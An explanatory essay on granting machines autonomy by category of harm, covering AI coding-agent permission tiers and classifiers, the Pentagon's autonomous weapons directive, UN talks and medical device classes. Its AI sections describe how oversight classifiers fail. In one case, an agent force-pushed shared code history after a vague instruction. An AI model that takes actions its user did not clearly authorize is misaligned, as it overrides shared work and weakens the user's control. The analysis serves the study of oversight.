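# Granting AI autonomy by category of harm, and how well the categories predict harm

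## What it means to tie autonomy to the harm at stake

An AI coding agent is a program that writes and runs software on a user's behalf. It is typically allowed to edit a file in the user's project without asking, but must ask before it deletes a database that other people share. Both actions change stored data, and the agent may be equally good at both. The rules differ because a mistake with the database could do more harm. The user can restore the old version of the file in seconds, while the database may hold the only copy of a company's records.

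Some rules set a machine's autonomy, meaning its freedom to act without a person's approval, according to the harm at stake. Such rules also exist outside software. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons is less strict about some nonlethal systems than about lethal ones, and medical device regulators review devices in higher risk classes more closely. These rules all rely on the assumption that an action's category predicts the harm it will do.

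### Categories, placing rules and tiers

Every scheme that ties autonomy to the harm at stake has three parts. Consequence categories group actions or devices by the harm people expect from them. A placing rule determines which category a particular action belongs to. Each category has a tier, which sets the amount of autonomy or review.

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, for example, sorts tools into low, medium and high risk. A tool is a function through which an agent acts, such as one that sends email. Developers rate each tool by whether it only reads data or also writes it, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and what financial impact it could have. The rating then triggers an automatic response, such as a pause for further checks.

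*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common set of autonomy tiers. The agent can search the web or read files without asking, and the system logs these actions. When the agent saves a draft email, the system notifies the user, but the agent carries on. Before an irreversible or costly action, the agent must stop and get approval. Users can change these thresholds, or the software can learn them, so that someone who always approves web searches is no longer asked. With learned thresholds, a run of easy approvals loosens the review of an action even though its category hasn't changed and no one has reassessed the harm.

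Tying autonomy to harm depends heavily on the rule that sorts actions into categories, and that rule can be very simple. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, one such rule sorts actions by location. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that edits inside the project directory go ahead without a check because the user can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of every file. Shell commands and changes outside the project go to a classifier, a second AI model that approves or blocks them. Its default rules target actions such as mass-deleting cloud storage or changing shared resources that the agent did not create. Location is easy to check and leaves little room for dispute. But an edit that introduces a bug goes through unchecked, just like one that fixes a typo, and the scheme relies on somebody reading the changes later.

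Three dividing lines recur across fields: lethal or nonlethal, reversible or irreversible, and above or below a sum of money. Money is the easiest to apply because a program can read the amount off a payment request, though a loss that one payer would barely notice could ruin another. Reversibility takes more judgment. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve classes of action for financial agents. It counts drafting a memo as fully reversible, merging code as semi-reversible, blocking a bank card as partially reversible, and releasing a wire transfer as irreversible. The twelfth class, in which an agent creates other agents or hands them credentials, does not really fit that scale and is labeled "amplifying" because the danger comes from what the new agents might do. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for how much an action can affect if it goes wrong.

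### Why not review everything

The practical case for these schemes starts with the limits of human attention. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, the requests to approve one action before it runs. Most of these actions are presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, so they do push back when the question seems worth reading. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt per session showed a plainly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing prompts with its classifier, which is a reason for some caution, but the pattern fits the ordinary experience of clicking through dialog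 boxes.

If reviewers' attention wears out, it makes sense to reserve it for actions where mistakes would do the most harm, and there may be few of these. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a Claude model to judge a sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions that agents took through software. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Requiring human review for only those calls would stop about one in 125. The estimate is rough because the model saw each call in isolation, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where version control makes actions unusually easy to undo.

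The same research found that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Newcomers to Claude Code let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic concludes that people can oversee an agent well without approving every action, as long as they can step in when it matters. But stepping in after the agent has acted only helps if someone can still stop or repair the damage, which is a reason to require approval before irreversible actions.

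Engineers were working on this problem long before AI agents existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) describes ten levels of automation for controlling remotely operated underwater vehicles, from a human who does everything to a computer that decides and acts alone. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so a machine might collect data freely but need permission to act. The paper's criteria for how much to automate include the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action.

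### Severity, probability, reversibility and authorization

A review is worth having when the chance of a mistake, times the chance that the approver catches it, times the loss it would cause, exceeds the value of the attention the review takes. A consequence category mainly describes the loss. People can easily read more into it because the word "risk" tends to be used for four separate properties: severity (how bad the harm is if it happens), probability (how likely it is to happen), reversibility (whether anyone can restore the earlier state), and authorization (whether the person entitled to decide has agreed to the action).

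Suppose an agent buys a fully refundable train ticket that nobody authorized. The severity is low, and the probability of a lasting loss depends on whether anyone notices before the refund deadline. Because the purchase is reversible, a gate for irreversible actions would let it through. Now suppose a customer tells an agent to wire the deposit on a house. The account number is very likely correct, but a mistake would be severe and perhaps permanent, so the same gate would stop the payment even though the customer authorized it.

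*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five reversibility classes for the actions of AI agents. Waghmare and Sufi do not treat these classes as a substitute for severity or authorization, because an action with a remedy can still do serious harm before the remedy arrives. The classes also leave out the probability of a malfunction, since they describe only what happens when a tool works as requested.

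Other measures mix the properties. When Anthropic graded flagged Claude Code sessions, it separated harm from authorization by using one scale for the severity of the harm and another for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. However, the severity scale also includes reversibility. A fully reversible action confined to the user's own workspace, like overwriting a scratch file, scores 0; deleting rows from a production database (the live one that customers depend on) scores 7; and irreversible harm to a whole company scores 10. An outage that stops a business for a day but has no lasting effects has no obvious place on this scale. OpenAI's ratings combine even more into a single value. Two tools can both be rated "medium", one because it needs broad account permissions and the other because it spends small amounts of money, and an approver who sees only the rating cannot tell which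 concern applies.

Authorization can be harder to judge than danger. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its classifier had wrongly allowed, it found that the classifier had usually recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had authorized the action. For example, one user told the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier took this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. A more detailed list of consequences would not have prevented this error.

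### Reversible, compensable and irreversible

Many agent rules depend on reversibility. An action is reversible if someone can fully restore the earlier state. It is compensable if nobody can fully undo it but a remedy, such as a refund minus a fee, can limit the loss. It is irreversible if there is no such remedy.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) states this formally. An action *a* is reversible if there is a second action $a^{-1}$ such that

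$$\text{exec}(a^{-1}) \circ \text{exec}(a) \equiv \text{id}$$

which means that carrying out *a* and then $a^{-1}$ leaves the world as if nothing had happened. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but some further action brings the world to an acceptable state. An action counts as irreversible if no compensation exists or if its cost is prohibitive.

*POLAR* (2026) turns the distinction into a score. An action with an exact inverse scores its weight, $w_a$. A compensable action scores $w_a(1 - w_{\text{loss}})$, where $w_{\text{loss}}$ is the part that is not recovered. For example, a purchase with a cancellation fee would score 0.9 if $w_a = 1$ and $w_{\text{loss}} = 0.1$. Irreversible actions and actions with side effects outside the system score zero.

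Waghmare and Sufi set three demanding conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The agent, or whoever it acts for, must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. No outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. A deleted public message fails the last condition because its readers still know what it contained. The five classes follow from these conditions, and each has a suggested tier.

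| Class | What puts an action there | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | It changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known remedy reaches an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or draw on an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
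| R4, irreversible | It discloses information, destroys something for good or has other effects beyond remedy | Never act alone |

A reversible action may not stay reversible. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a file, let a second writer change a different paragraph, and then restored the saved copy of the whole file. In all four versions of the test, this brought back the original text, so the undo succeeded by the narrow definition, but it also erased the second writer's work. An action's reversibility therefore depends on when it is undone, and decreases as other people build on the result.

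Compensable actions are the hardest to classify with a single line between safe and unsafe. *Revisable by Design* sets the upper limit of this category by how much compensation costs, and an amount that is prohibitive for one payer is trivial for another. Schemes also disagree about which side of the line these actions belong on. A comparison system in *POLAR* asks a model to label each action reversible or irreversible, and tells it to use "irreversible" only for actions that nobody can undo or compensate for. A purchase with a cancellation fee therefore counts as reversible. Under the policy in the table, the same purchase needs approval unless the user has set a budget for it.

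### Two ways a category can fail

A consequence category can fail because people or programs place actions in it inconsistently. Anthropic notes, for example, that uploading code to an online repository can be routine or a leak, depending on whether the repository is private or public. A rule based only on the command will treat the two uploads alike, while a rule that also includes the destination will separate them. Two reviewers with different habits may also disagree about how to classify both uploads.

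A category can also predict harm poorly when everyone applies it correctly. A block on a bank card takes a minute to lift, so "partially reversible" is a fair label, but the cardholder may already have been stranded at an airport overnight. A nonlethal weapon can meet every design requirement for its category and still kill some of the people it hits. Clearer definitions help people classify things consistently, but they don't correct wrong expectations about how much harm a correctly classified thing will do. Perfect agreement among raters would not reveal the problem either.

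The evidence divides along the same lines. Rating studies, in which several people or models label the same items, measure how consistently they assign categories. Controlled experiments test whether approvers stop the dangerous actions that reach them, and how much harm supposedly mild actions do under known conditions. Records of deaths, device recalls, financial losses and agent incidents show what harm has occurred under the milder categories in ordinary use. These records need a denominator, such as the number of uses, people or devices, because ten deaths in ten thousand uses is a far higher rate than ten deaths in ten million. Of these sources, only theory can explain what any scheme loses when it uses a category in place of the harm itself.

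## The written rules for weapons

The US military's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The definition does not depend on how much harm the weapon does, and the directive covers both lethal and nonlethal force. The force can be kinetic, such as a bullet or a ramming drone, or non-kinetic, such as microwaves that disable electronics.

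The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or unarmed platforms such as surveillance drones. The severity of the possible harm can't explain these exclusions, since a mine can kill whoever sets it off, with no human decision at that moment, and a cyberattack on a power grid could cut off a hospital's power.

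### Two approvals before a weapon reaches the field

An autonomous weapon that the directive covers and does not exempt must pass senior review twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must approve it before fielding. For a major program, formal development begins at "Milestone B", the start of engineering and manufacturing development. Research before formal development needs no senior approval.

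Before approving development, the officials check that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The weapon must also keep to the time and area its commander intends. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get more input from an operator. Before approving fielding, the officials look for test results from realistic conditions and proof that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it doesn't behave as intended.

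These reviews differ from an AI agent's permission prompts because officials approve the weapon's design rather than each attack. Once fielded, the weapon can fire many times without their further approval, although its operators must still follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures have changed substantially.

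### The four exemptions

Weapons for four kinds of use do not require senior review. They still go through the ordinary acquisition process, and the directive's rules on testing, training and human judgment still apply.

| Exempt use | Who selects the targets | Permitted targets | Permitted force | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | An operator | People or materiel | Any | Attack or defense |
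| Defense of bases with personnel and of crewed platforms | The weapon, under an operator who can stop it | Materiel | Any | Local defense against time-critical or saturation attacks |
| Defense of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels | The weapon, under an operator who can stop it | Materiel | Any | Defense |
| Nonlethal, non-kinetic force | The weapon | Materiel | Nonlethal and non-kinetic only | Attack or defense |

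Only the last row depends on how severe the intended harm is, and it also requires that the force be non-kinetic and the target be equipment. The directive exempts many lethal weapons from senior review but requires it for an autonomous Taser aimed at people. It is often misread as letting nonlethal weapons act alone and reserving senior review for lethal ones.

The semi-autonomous exemption depends on who selects the target. An operator may select a single target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank is not a specific group, so a missile that searches for any tank of that model is autonomous, while one that homes in on a chosen formation is semi-autonomous. Some "fire and forget" missiles qualify as semi-autonomous only if the crew launches them so that the seeker is likely to find only the selected targets when it switches on. A weapon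 that also has an autonomous mode loses the exemption.

The two defensive exemptions apply only when the target is materiel, but materiel can have people inside. The Pentagon's separate instruction on the human effects of nonlethal weapons lists vehicles, vessels, aircraft and buildings as examples of materiel. The exemptions also require an operator who can end an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur." When many missiles arrive at once, that operator may have only seconds to notice a mistake.

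The need for speed is a good reason to let a defensive weapon fire without human approval, but a weaker reason to skip senior review, which takes place long before any attack. A better argument for these exemptions is that a defensive system has the narrower task of attacking objects that are attacking something, usually near the place it protects.

### Three weapons on the flow chart

The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. The chart first exempts weapons covered by an earlier senior approval and those intended only for semi-autonomous use. It then exempts weapons for the two defensive uses, and finally those that apply nonlethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. Any other weapon needs senior review. The examples below are hypothetical new designs without an earlier approval.

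The first is a ship's gun that detects incoming missiles and fires at them by itself while a sailor stands by to stop it. The gun selects its own targets, so it isn't semi-autonomous. But it is exempt because it has a supervisor, fires at materiel, and defends a crewed ship against attacks that leave little time to react. The exemption applies even though the gun could kill everyone on board an airliner it mistook for a missile.

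The second is a microwave device that picks out approaching speedboats and stalls their engines. It fails both defensive tests because no one supervises it. It passes the last test if it qualifies as nonlethal, because microwaves are non-kinetic and a boat is materiel. If the designers replaced the microwaves with a net that jams the propeller, the device would probably need senior review. Dragging a net into a propeller looks like kinetic force, although the directive doesn't define the term. The people on board would face much the same danger either way, of being adrift without power.

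The third is a sentry robot that fires a Taser at anyone who climbs a fence. The robot selects its own targets and they are people, so it meets none of the chart's conditions and must go through both reviews. If a guard selected each intruder and the robot only aimed and fired, it would be semi-autonomous and exempt, even if it carried a rifle. For weapons aimed at people, whether senior review applies depends on who selects the target, not on whether the weapon is lethal.

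Each result also depends on how the military intends to use the weapon. The acquisition rules must require a record of why a weapon is exempt. A working group of Pentagon offices can advise on doubtful cases, but only when a military service or agency asks. Commanders need senior approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption. The directive applies only to the Defense Department, so it does not bind police departments.

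### What the Pentagon means by nonlethal

Department of Defense Directive 3000.03E, *DoD Executive Agent for Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW), and NLW Policy* (2013), defines nonlethal weapons as those "explicitly designed and primarily employed to incapacitate" people or materiel immediately, while minimizing deaths, permanent injuries and unwanted damage. The definition depends on design, main use and intent, and sets no maximum death rate. According to the policy, developers and users intend to keep the probability of death and serious injury low, but nonlethal weapons "do not, and are not intended to, eliminate risk."

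The companion instruction, the Department of Defense's *Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW) Human Effects Characterization* (2012), states explicitly that nonlethal weapons need not have a "zero probability" of causing death, permanent injury or permanent damage. A death therefore doesn't show that the weapon is in the wrong category.

Both documents also describe the effects of nonlethal weapons as reversible, or "relatively reversible", meaning that the target can return to how it functioned before. Reversibility is usually measured by the time and effort that recovery takes. This definition is looser than the one for AI agents, which requires full restoration of the earlier state. A person who recovers after a week in the hospital functions as before, but has still lost the week and suffered the pain.

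The Pentagon measures this reversibility in people by the "risk of significant injury", which is the chance that the weapon directly causes death, a permanent injury, or an injury that needs medical care at level 1 or above. Level 0 is care that people can give themselves or each other, with help from soldiers trained in basic lifesaving. Level 1 is a first responder's care, including resuscitation and stabilization, and level 2 includes advanced emergency treatment and surgery.

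The measure is more informative than the word "nonlethal", but it still groups very different outcomes together. Suppose one weapon leaves 1% of its targets in need of emergency care and kills none, while another kills 1% and leaves the rest unhurt. Both have a 1% risk of significant injury. The word "directly" is also ambiguous. A person who loses muscle control may be hurt mainly by the fall, and it is unclear from the instruction whether such an injury counts.

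There is also no general limit on this risk. The offices that write a weapon's requirements choose an acceptable level for that weapon, with input from the troops who will use it. An independent board of medical and safety officers reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The instruction grades the evidence from 1 (theory and paper studies) to 9 (data from operational testing and fielding), but a weapon does not have to reach any particular grade.

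Weapons that target materiel can endanger people. The instruction requires that nonlethal effects against materiel remain nonlethal to people, and developers must estimate the risk of significant injury to anyone nearby. For the microwave device, those people would include passengers on a boat that loses power in rough water. But the nonlethal weapons policy allows forces to use nonlethal and lethal weapons together. The device could stop a boat to make it easier to hit with a gun, and the device would still count as nonlethal.

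### Severity and software control in MIL-STD-882E

Directive 3000.09 also cites a Department of Defense safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, which sorts accidents, or "mishaps," by severity. The term is limited mainly to unintentional harm. It excludes the deaths of enemy soldiers hit by a missile aimed at them, but includes an unintended death from a nonlethal weapon, which belongs in the highest severity category.

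The 2012 text has four severity categories, and a mishap can fall into one because of harm to people, environmental damage or monetary loss. Engineers combine the severity with one of six probability levels, from "frequent" to "eliminated", to rate each hazard as high, serious, medium or low risk. Unless it has been eliminated, a hazard that could kill someone is rated at least medium, even if its probability is "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. A hazard that could injure someone badly enough to make them miss a day of work can be rated serious if the injury happens often enough.

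The standard treats software separately because engineers find it hard to estimate how likely a single software function is to fail. It replaces probability with five software control categories, based on how much the software can do before something or someone can intervene. "Autonomous" software controls hazardous hardware with no chance for anyone to step in and prevent a mishap. "Semi-autonomous" software leaves time for an independent safeguard to act. "Redundant fault tolerant" software issues commands that another controller must complete, with independent backups. "Influential" software only provides information that helps an operator decide. The lowest category is for software with no effect on safety.

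Combining software control with severity gives an index from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most thorough checking. The table leaves out software with no safety impact, which always gets a 5.

| Severity | Harm to people | Monetary loss | Autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Redundant fault tolerant | Influential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
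| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries that may put at least three people in the hospital | $1 million to under $10 million | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Marginal | Injury with at least one lost workday | $100,000 to under $1 million | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Negligible | Injury without a lost workday | Under $100,000 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

At index 1, engineers must analyze the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 4, they need only run safety-specific tests. More autonomy therefore requires more checking, except for negligible mishaps, where the index stays at 4.

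Severity tables have well-known defects as measures of risk, but this one corrects for a weakness of the nonlethal category. The microwave device is in the mildest category, and so exempt from senior review, because its intended effect is mild. A different office applies the safety standard, which rates the device by its worst plausible accident. Passengers could drown, so the same device can fall in the gravest category. If its software can fire with no chance for anyone to intervene, it falls under index 1.

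### Waivers, undefined terms and what Congress can see

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, has criticized the directive for allowing waivers and leaving important terms undefined. The text supports both complaints. The deputy secretary of defense can waive both senior reviews for "urgent military need" at the request of one under secretary or the vice chairman. All four officials who can request a waiver are also reviewers. The waiver has no stated time limit, but it covers only the rules on senior review, so the requirements for testing and a legal review still apply. The glossary defines neither "urgent military need" nor "appropriate levels of human judgment".

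The US government has defended the vagueness as deliberate. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a 2018 government paper arguing that "appropriate" must be flexible because the right amount of human judgment varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon. Another 2018 paper argued that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less danger to civilians. These are reasonable arguments against a single rule for every weapon, but they do little to justify the waiver, since an urgent need for a weapon doesn't make it more reliable.

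There is also disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, July 2026) argues for updating the department's definitions. Even the Congressional Research Service presents the directive's definition of autonomous weapon systems as a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapon systems, though the definition doesn't contain the word "lethal".

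Outsiders can't easily tell how the exemptions work in practice. In 2019, seven years after the Pentagon first issued the directive, its officials said that no weapon had yet needed senior review. The department may have been building few autonomous weapons, or the exemptions may have covered nearly all of them. US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, but as of March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing them.

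Congress has responded with reporting requirements. Under the defense act for fiscal 2024, the secretary of defense must notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2025 act requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 act requires notice of any waiver. These laws don't change the directive's categories or exemptions. In March, the January 2023 version of the directive was still the most recent. That month, the Congressional Research Service raised the questions of whether lawmakers should limit use without human involvement and whether the review process is adequate.

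### The word "lethal" at the United Nations

International negotiators have argued over whether lethality should be part of the definition of these weapons. A Group of Governmental Experts has discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. The group works by consensus. Its *Rolling text* (2025) describes these systems as combinations of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The name includes the word "lethal", but the quoted phrase does not require that anyone die. The group's chair removed a passage defining "lethal" from an earlier draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

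Delegates resumed the argument on August 31, 2026, when the chair proposed adding "with lethal force" to the description. Israel, Greece and Japan supported the addition, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Greece called lethality a crucial element. Japan argued that the addition would not exclude weapons that cause no loss of life, because a later subparagraph expressly covers them. Germany could accept the addition as long as that subparagraph stayed.

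Belgium worried that the phrase would exclude cyber weapons and "less than lethal" weapons. Denmark pointed out that the humanitarian law on means and methods of warfare has no lethality criterion. Norway and Canada preferred just "force", a Swiss proposal that Belgium and Denmark could also accept. In another United Nations transcript, Sierra Leone asked to delete "lethal" throughout the text. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots has made the same request, arguing that lethality is an effect of a weapon and not a characteristic.

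That argument also applies to the Pentagon's nonlethal category. Whether a shot kills depends on the weapon, the person it hits, where it hits and how soon help arrives. A treaty limited to lethal weapons would need a way to predict from a weapon's design whether it will kill, and a state could avoid the treaty by declaring that it intended only to incapacitate. The compromise subparagraph avoids the problem by keeping "lethal" in the name while covering weapons that don't kill.

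The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would restrict autonomous weapons mainly by what they target. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports the draft description and opposes narrowing it, but proposes two further rules, one of which would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also warns that police and other security forces might adopt these weapons.

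The other rule would limit autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, missiles and warships. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops and lose that status once they get off. A tank is much less likely to change status between the decision to attack and the strike, so its category is a more reliable predictor of harm. The Pentagon's nonlethal exemption has no comparable limit, so it can apply to a vehicle whose status may change.

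The expert group adopted its report by consensus on September 4, 2026, its chair later told a United Nations preparatory committee. Turkey said before the adoption that it would join only on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations, according to the United Nations transcript. Member states met in Geneva in November. About 100 countries favored legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, Geo News reported in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). On November 21 the meeting agreed to further talks to develop rules within two years, but left open whether they will be binding.

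## The written rules for medical devices

Medical device regulators, like the Pentagon's senior reviewers, approve a design rather than each use of it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has defined about 1,700 generic types of device and assigned each to one of three classes. The class depends on how much regulation a device needs to be safe and effective, according to the FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device*. A device that could do serious harm can therefore be in the middle class if the FDA thinks it knows how to control the danger.

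### Three classes and the review each brings

| Device class | The FDA's description | Requirements | Usual review before sale | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low to moderate risk | General controls, such as registration and labeling | None | Elastic bandage |
| II | Moderate to high risk | General controls, plus special controls for that type of device, such as particular tests | 510(k) clearance | Infusion pump |
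| III | High risk | General controls, plus premarket approval | Premarket approval | Replacement heart valve |

The risk descriptions come from the FDA's *Regulatory Controls*, and they overlap. A moderate-risk device could be in class I or class II, and a high-risk device could be in class II or class III.

Premarket approval is the most stringent route. The FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* requires the maker to present valid scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective for its intended use.

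A 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the device law, requires much less. The maker must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology can differ if the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and the maker's data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Laboratory tests are often enough, and most submissions contain no new clinical trial.

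This makes sense for a slightly redesigned thermometer. But the predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, in a chain that can go back to products sold before the 1976 device law. Small differences can add up over several generations without anyone testing the latest version in patients. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, concluded in 2011 that a process based on equivalence cannot evaluate safety and effectiveness. Recall records give some idea of how much harm the process fails to prevent.

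### How a device moves down a class

A new type of device with no predicate starts in class III by default, however mild its risks. Its maker can file a De Novo request, arguing that general controls, alone or with special controls, are enough to make the device safe and effective. If the FDA agrees, it puts the device in class I or II, and later products can use it as a predicate.

In 2018 the FDA took this route with IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives its result without a doctor interpreting the images. The FDA put it in class II, and in 2020 a competitor called EyeArt reached the market through an ordinary 510(k).

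The FDA can also move an existing type of device down a class if it decides that lighter controls would be enough. In 2020 it moved software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms and some other medical images from class III to class II. A missed tumor was still as dangerous, but the FDA had gained experience with such software and had written special controls for testing it. A lower class can therefore mean that regulators understand a harm better.

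### The international table for software

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), whose members include the FDA and the European Commission, published a framework in 2014 for software that does a medical job by itself rather than running a machine such as a pump. The framework sorts software by the patient's condition and the role of the software's output.

A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to prevent death or long-term disability. It is serious if timely action matters for limiting lasting harm or avoiding unnecessary treatment. Other conditions are non-serious. Software "treats or diagnoses" if people act on its output immediately or soon. It "drives" management if its output guides the next step, for example by flagging early signs of disease, and it "informs" management if it only supplies information or options.

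The table gives the IMDRF category, where IV has the greatest impact on patients. The parentheses show the class that the European Union's guidance on medical software pairs with each cell.

| Patient's condition | Treat or diagnose | Drive management | Inform management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV (EU class III) | III (EU class IIb) | II (EU class IIa) |
| Serious | III (EU class IIb) | II (EU class IIa) | I (EU class IIa) |
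| Non-serious | II (EU class IIa) | I (EU class IIa) | I (EU class IIa) |

IDx-DR, for example, falls in category III because it diagnoses a serious condition. The program runs on a computer and reads images from a separate camera, so the framework covers it. Diabetic eye disease counts as serious because it can cause permanent blindness, usually over months or years, and timely treatment often prevents this. The program detects the disease without a doctor reading the image, so its role is to diagnose.

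The last step is debatable, because a positive result sends the patient to an eye specialist, who examines the eye again before treating it. One could reasonably argue that the program only drives management, which would put it in category II.

Neither reading accounts for how often the program is wrong. In the trial that supported its authorization, the program caught about 87% of patients with the disease (Abràmoff et al., 2018). A program that caught half of them would be in the same cell. The framework measures how much a correct or incorrect result matters, and leaves the chance of error to other parts of the review.

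The IMDRF categories have no legal force, and the FDA has been moving away from them. In January 2026 it withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reported. That guidance came from the IMDRF and used these categories.

### Irreversible harm in Europe's Rule 11

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has four classes of device: I, IIa, IIb and III. Makers of most class I devices can declare for themselves that they comply, while an outside organization must assess devices in the higher classes.

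Rule 11 classifies software by the harm that could follow from a decision based on it. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class III if those decisions may cause "death or an irreversible deterioration of a person's state of health", and in class IIb if they may cause a serious deterioration or a surgical intervention. Monitoring software has its own provisions, and all other software is in class I.

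The word "may" has no probability attached. Read literally, the rule would put IDx-DR in class III, because a missed case can end in permanent blindness. The EU's guidance would put it in class IIb if it diagnoses a serious condition, or IIa if it only drives clinical management. These classes are lower because the guidance uses the IMDRF's distinctions about the software's role, which Rule 11 barely mentions. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the regulation that would lower the class of some software.

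Rule 11 also applies "irreversible" to the patient's health, whereas the rules for AI agents apply it to the action itself. A misdiagnosis that a doctor can correct in seconds therefore still counts as dangerous if the patient might lose their sight before anyone corrects it.

### Device class does not measure autonomy

A mechanical heart valve makes no decisions, but it is in class III, above IDx-DR, which makes a diagnosis without a doctor and is in class II. The valve is in the higher class because its failure can kill the patient and surgeons can't easily replace it.

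Surgical robots show the same mismatch. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) graded 49 robots that the FDA allowed onto the market between 2015 and 2023. At level 1 of their scale, the robot assists while the surgeon stays in control. At level 2, it carries out a specific task that the surgeon starts. At level 3, it proposes a plan for the surgeon to approve. At level 4, it makes decisions under supervision, and at level 5, it needs no human. About 86% of the robots were at level 1, and 6% had reached level 3. Most of the robots came to market through 510(k) clearance, so robots with quite different levels of autonomy had the same kind of review.

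Some rules connect the two scales. The IMDRF's columns partly measure autonomy, since software that informs a doctor leaves more of the decision to the doctor than software that diagnoses. The EU's AI Act links the scales more directly. It treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment, and high-risk systems must allow effective human oversight once that part of the Act applies. In the United States, whether the device rules apply depends partly on whether a doctor can check the software's reasoning.

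### Software and wellness products outside the device rules

Congress exempted some software for doctors from the definition of a medical device in 2016, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and sensors.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
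3. It supports a health professional or gives one recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

None of these criteria mentions the severity of the possible harm. An alert about a fatal drug interaction can be exempt, while a program that looks for mild acne in photographs fails the first criterion. The FDA can, however, bring exempt software back under the device rules if it finds that serious harm is reasonably likely.

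The FDA interprets the criteria in guidance that is not legally binding. The current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), was issued on January 29, 2026 and replaced one from three weeks earlier. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* explains that under the January guidance, software that estimates a patient's future heart risk from established data, such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, can fall outside the device rules, while software that predicts an imminent event is a device. Software for patients or their caregivers doesn't qualify for the exemption, because no professional reviews the recommendation before the decision is made.

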